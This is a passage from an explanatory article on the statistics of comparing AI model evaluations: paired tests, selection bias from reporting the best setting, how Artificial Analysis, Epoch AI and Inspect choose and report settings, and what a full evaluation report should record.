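A gain this large would have been just as likely by chance as a loss, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or about 0.58. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. With 13 changes, the split would have to be at least 11 to 2 for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

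A high p-value doesn't show that the two settings are equally good. If *b* tasks are lost and *c* are gained out of *n*, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

which is 4.0 points here. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5. Someone who ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as separate samples would get a standard error of 5.5 points. To reach 4.0 without pairing, they would need nearly twice as many tasks.

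With only 89 tasks, the interval is still too wide to detect such a small change. If the true fall were 3.4 points and 15% of tasks changed result, an evaluator would need about 1,000 tasks, run once at each level, for an 80% chance of a significant result. *evalci* (2026), a free program for comparing evaluations, can do this calculation before a test begins.

With several attempts per question, the evaluator can use the success rate on each question instead of a pass or fail. If a model answers a question correctly in two of five attempts at medium effort and four of five at high, the difference for that question is 0.4. The average difference across all *n* questions is the change in score, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*. Miller recommends publishing these paired differences and their standard errors whenever a report compares models.

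*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* shows how fragile results from a few tasks can be. Its main comparison, chosen in advance, was xhigh against low effort. Xhigh solved six tasks that low effort failed, and failed one that low effort solved (p = 0.125). In a secondary comparison, high effort gained seven tasks and lost none (p = 0.016). A single task accounts for most of the difference between the two p-values. When the researchers reran ten tasks whose results had changed, both effort levels solved six.

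The second p-value looks more convincing, and researchers who had not named their main comparison in advance might have reported only that one. Holm's correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. Five effort levels give ten pairs, so if 0.016 had been the smallest of ten p-values, the correction would have raised it to 0.16. *evalci* applies the correction to every comparison, including any the user might prefer to omit.

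### The bias from reporting the best setting

Reporting only the best score from several settings, as Cognition does on FrontierCode, usually overstates a model's performance. Suppose five settings are equally good, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be above the true value 31 times in 32, and on average it will be 1.16 standard deviations, or about 3.5 points, too high.

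With the same errors, the bias averages 1.7 points for two settings, 2.5 for three and 4.1 for seven.

In practice the bias is often smaller. When every setting runs on the same questions, a lucky choice of questions raises all the scores together and doesn't affect which one comes first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average bias for five settings falls from 3.5 points to 2.5. The bias also shrinks when one setting is much better than the rest, because that setting would score highest even without luck.

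The cleanest solution is to choose the setting on one group of questions and report its score on another. NAAIMES calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions to explore by hand, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

That split makes the final score less precise on a small test. If an evaluator keeps only 50 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions for the final score, that score's standard error doubles. The evaluator can instead split the questions in half, choose a setting using each half, score it on the other half, and average the two scores. Every question then counts towards the result, but none is used to score a setting it helped to choose. If the two halves favour different settings, the average describes the method of choosing rather than any one setting.

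A remedy that needs fewer resources is to discard the highest score and rerun the setting that produced it. This removes the effect of luck in the first run, but the setting may still happen to suit these particular questions.

### What Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Inspect do

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI publish scores, whereas Inspect is a tool for other evaluators and leaves most decisions to them.

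| | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI's benchmarking hub | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | The developer's recommendation, or 0.6 for reasoning models without one | The provider's default | Evaluator's choice, if the model accepts one |
| Effort | Separate results for different levels, with costs | Varies; its capabilities index uses the highest score | The provider's default unless the evaluator sets it |
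| Attempts per question | 1 to 5 in its main index | Usually 16 on GPQA Diamond and 8 on MATH Level 5 | Evaluator's choice |
| Records | Prompts and scoring rules | Task code, and full logs for most of its own tests | Full log of each run |

When evaluators publish a score and a cost for each effort level, as Artificial Analysis does, readers can compare models at their default settings, at their best settings or at equal cost. Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, however, shows only the effort level with the highest score.

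An index can give a short test as much weight as a much longer one. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 40 physics problems from CritPt carry 10% of the weight, the same as 1,000 questions from HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam. One CritPt problem therefore counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions.

Epoch AI lets anyone read the prompt, reply and score for each question on most of the tests it runs itself. Visitors must first solve a puzzle, to keep the questions out of models' training data. Since 2025, Epoch AI has also linked each run to the exact version of the code, as its *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains. These records let outsiders look for extraction and truncation errors that they couldn't detect from the score alone.

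Its charts use error bars of one standard error either side of each score, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time. Two bars of equal length can stop overlapping at a p-value of about 0.16, so a gap between them doesn't prove a real difference.

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines 59 benchmarks and uses each model's highest score across effort levels and providers to capture the upper end of what the model can do. That is a reasonable aim, and using the best provider also removes many serving faults, but the method favors models with more results to choose from.

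UK AISI's documentation for Inspect lists two settings that are easy to leave out of a report. One controls how much of a model's earlier reasoning goes back into the conversation: all of it, only the latest part, none, or an automatic choice. The other is a "pro" mode that makes GPT-5.6 and later OpenAI models do more work and is separate from the effort level. A report that gives only "max effort" for one of these models doesn't fully describe how much work the model did.

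Different evaluators can still get similar scores. Epoch AI compared its GPQA Diamond results with published scores for one leading model from each of eight developers. For each model, the two scores were within 3 points of each other, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
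| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% |

Mistral's published score came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. The other seven developers reported their own scores, which averaged 1.1 points above Epoch AI's. This rules out large exaggeration for these models, but not a small advantage from favourable settings. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points include chance variation in which questions are in the test. Because both sides used the same 198 questions, including this variation made the significance test less sensitive than it could have been.

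The agreement is also limited to older models on a simple multiple-choice test. Even there, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with its 10-point gap. Evaluators can differ on many more settings when they test agents.

### Cost and per-model tuning

This much testing can be expensive. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that running seven benchmarks on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, cost $2,767, compared with $109 for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. Running five effort levels five times each would cost roughly 25 times as much as a single run.

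An evaluator can learn most of the same things from fewer replies. On GPQA Diamond, five attempts at every question at all five levels would take 4,950 replies. An evaluator could instead try each level twice on 50 questions, then run the chosen level five times on the other 148, for a total of 1,240 replies. This reverses the proportions that NAAIMES suggests, but choosing among five levels needs less data than rewriting prompts, and NAAIMES presents those proportions as a rule of thumb. With so few tuning questions, the evaluator may choose a level a few points below the best, but the reported score for that level will still be free of selection bias.

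Evaluators can use one long run of an agent to score it at all smaller budgets, as *Beyond Success Rate* does. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit. An agent told it has only a dollar to spend might skip some checks and finish sooner, so the method may understate how well it could do on a smaller budget.

Some tests will remain too expensive to repeat, as ARC-AGI-3 was for GPT-6 Astra. A single run is still worth publishing if evaluators disclose that it is one and don't rank models on small score differences. NAAIMES considers it an open question which precautions an evaluator with little money should take first. Reading a sample of outputs is a strong candidate, because it costs almost nothing and can reveal errors of tens of points.

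When evaluators tune settings for each model, the scores partly measure the evaluators' skill. If someone spends a week on one model's prompts and an hour on another's, the comparison is unfair. But using the same prompts and token limits for every model isn't neutral either, as Manik and Wang's tests showed when Phi-4-Reasoning gave many unreadable replies.

A fair compromise is to give each model the same tuning time and the same list of permitted changes, then publish the untuned score beside the tuned one. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect, including changes they abandoned. METR adds a more demanding check, in which a second team tries to raise the score. If they quickly raise it by 20 points, the first score was a poor estimate of what the model could do.

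### What to report

Evaluators have no settled standard for reporting evaluations. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs and the grader's logs, and to record the model version, provider, code version and all settings.

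The table is an example of a short report, based on an invented comparison of two effort levels. High effort scored 4.5 points higher than medium, but the true benefit may be larger because the token limit cut off five times as many attempts at high effort.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does high effort solve more coding tasks than medium for this model? |
| Design | Identical settings except for effort |
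| Model and provider | Model A, version of 12 November 2026, through its developer's API |
| Dates of the runs | 1 to 3 December 2026 |
| Effort | Medium and high, both set explicitly; 21,000 and 48,000 reasoning tokens per attempt on average |
| Temperature | 1.0, the provider's default |
| Token limits | 64,000 per reply and 5 million per attempt |
| Prompt | No system message; full task prompt in the published logs |
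| Scaffold and tools | Command line only, no internet; version 2.3 |
| Memory | Reasoning retained between turns; compaction at 130,000 tokens |
| Tasks | 200, of which 50 for tuning and 150 for the final score |
| Settings tried | All five effort levels on the tuning tasks; medium and high chosen before the final runs |
| Attempts | 4 per task at each level, or 600 per level |
| Scoring | The benchmark's own tests; mean accuracy; 50 failed attempts read by hand, with no scoring faults found |
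| Hit a token limit | 6 at medium, 30 at high; counted as failures |
| Refusals | 2 at medium, 3 at high; counted as failures; no fallback model |
| Serving errors | 9 rejected requests, all successful on retry |
| Score | 67.0% at medium (402 of 600), 71.5% at high (429 of 600) |
| Paired difference | 4.5 points; 95% confidence interval 1.0 to 8.0, calculated from the 150 task-by-task differences |
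| Score if every attempt that hit a limit had succeeded | 68.0% at medium, 76.5% at high |
| Average cost per attempt | $0.42 at medium, $0.95 at high |
| Changes to the analysis plan | None |
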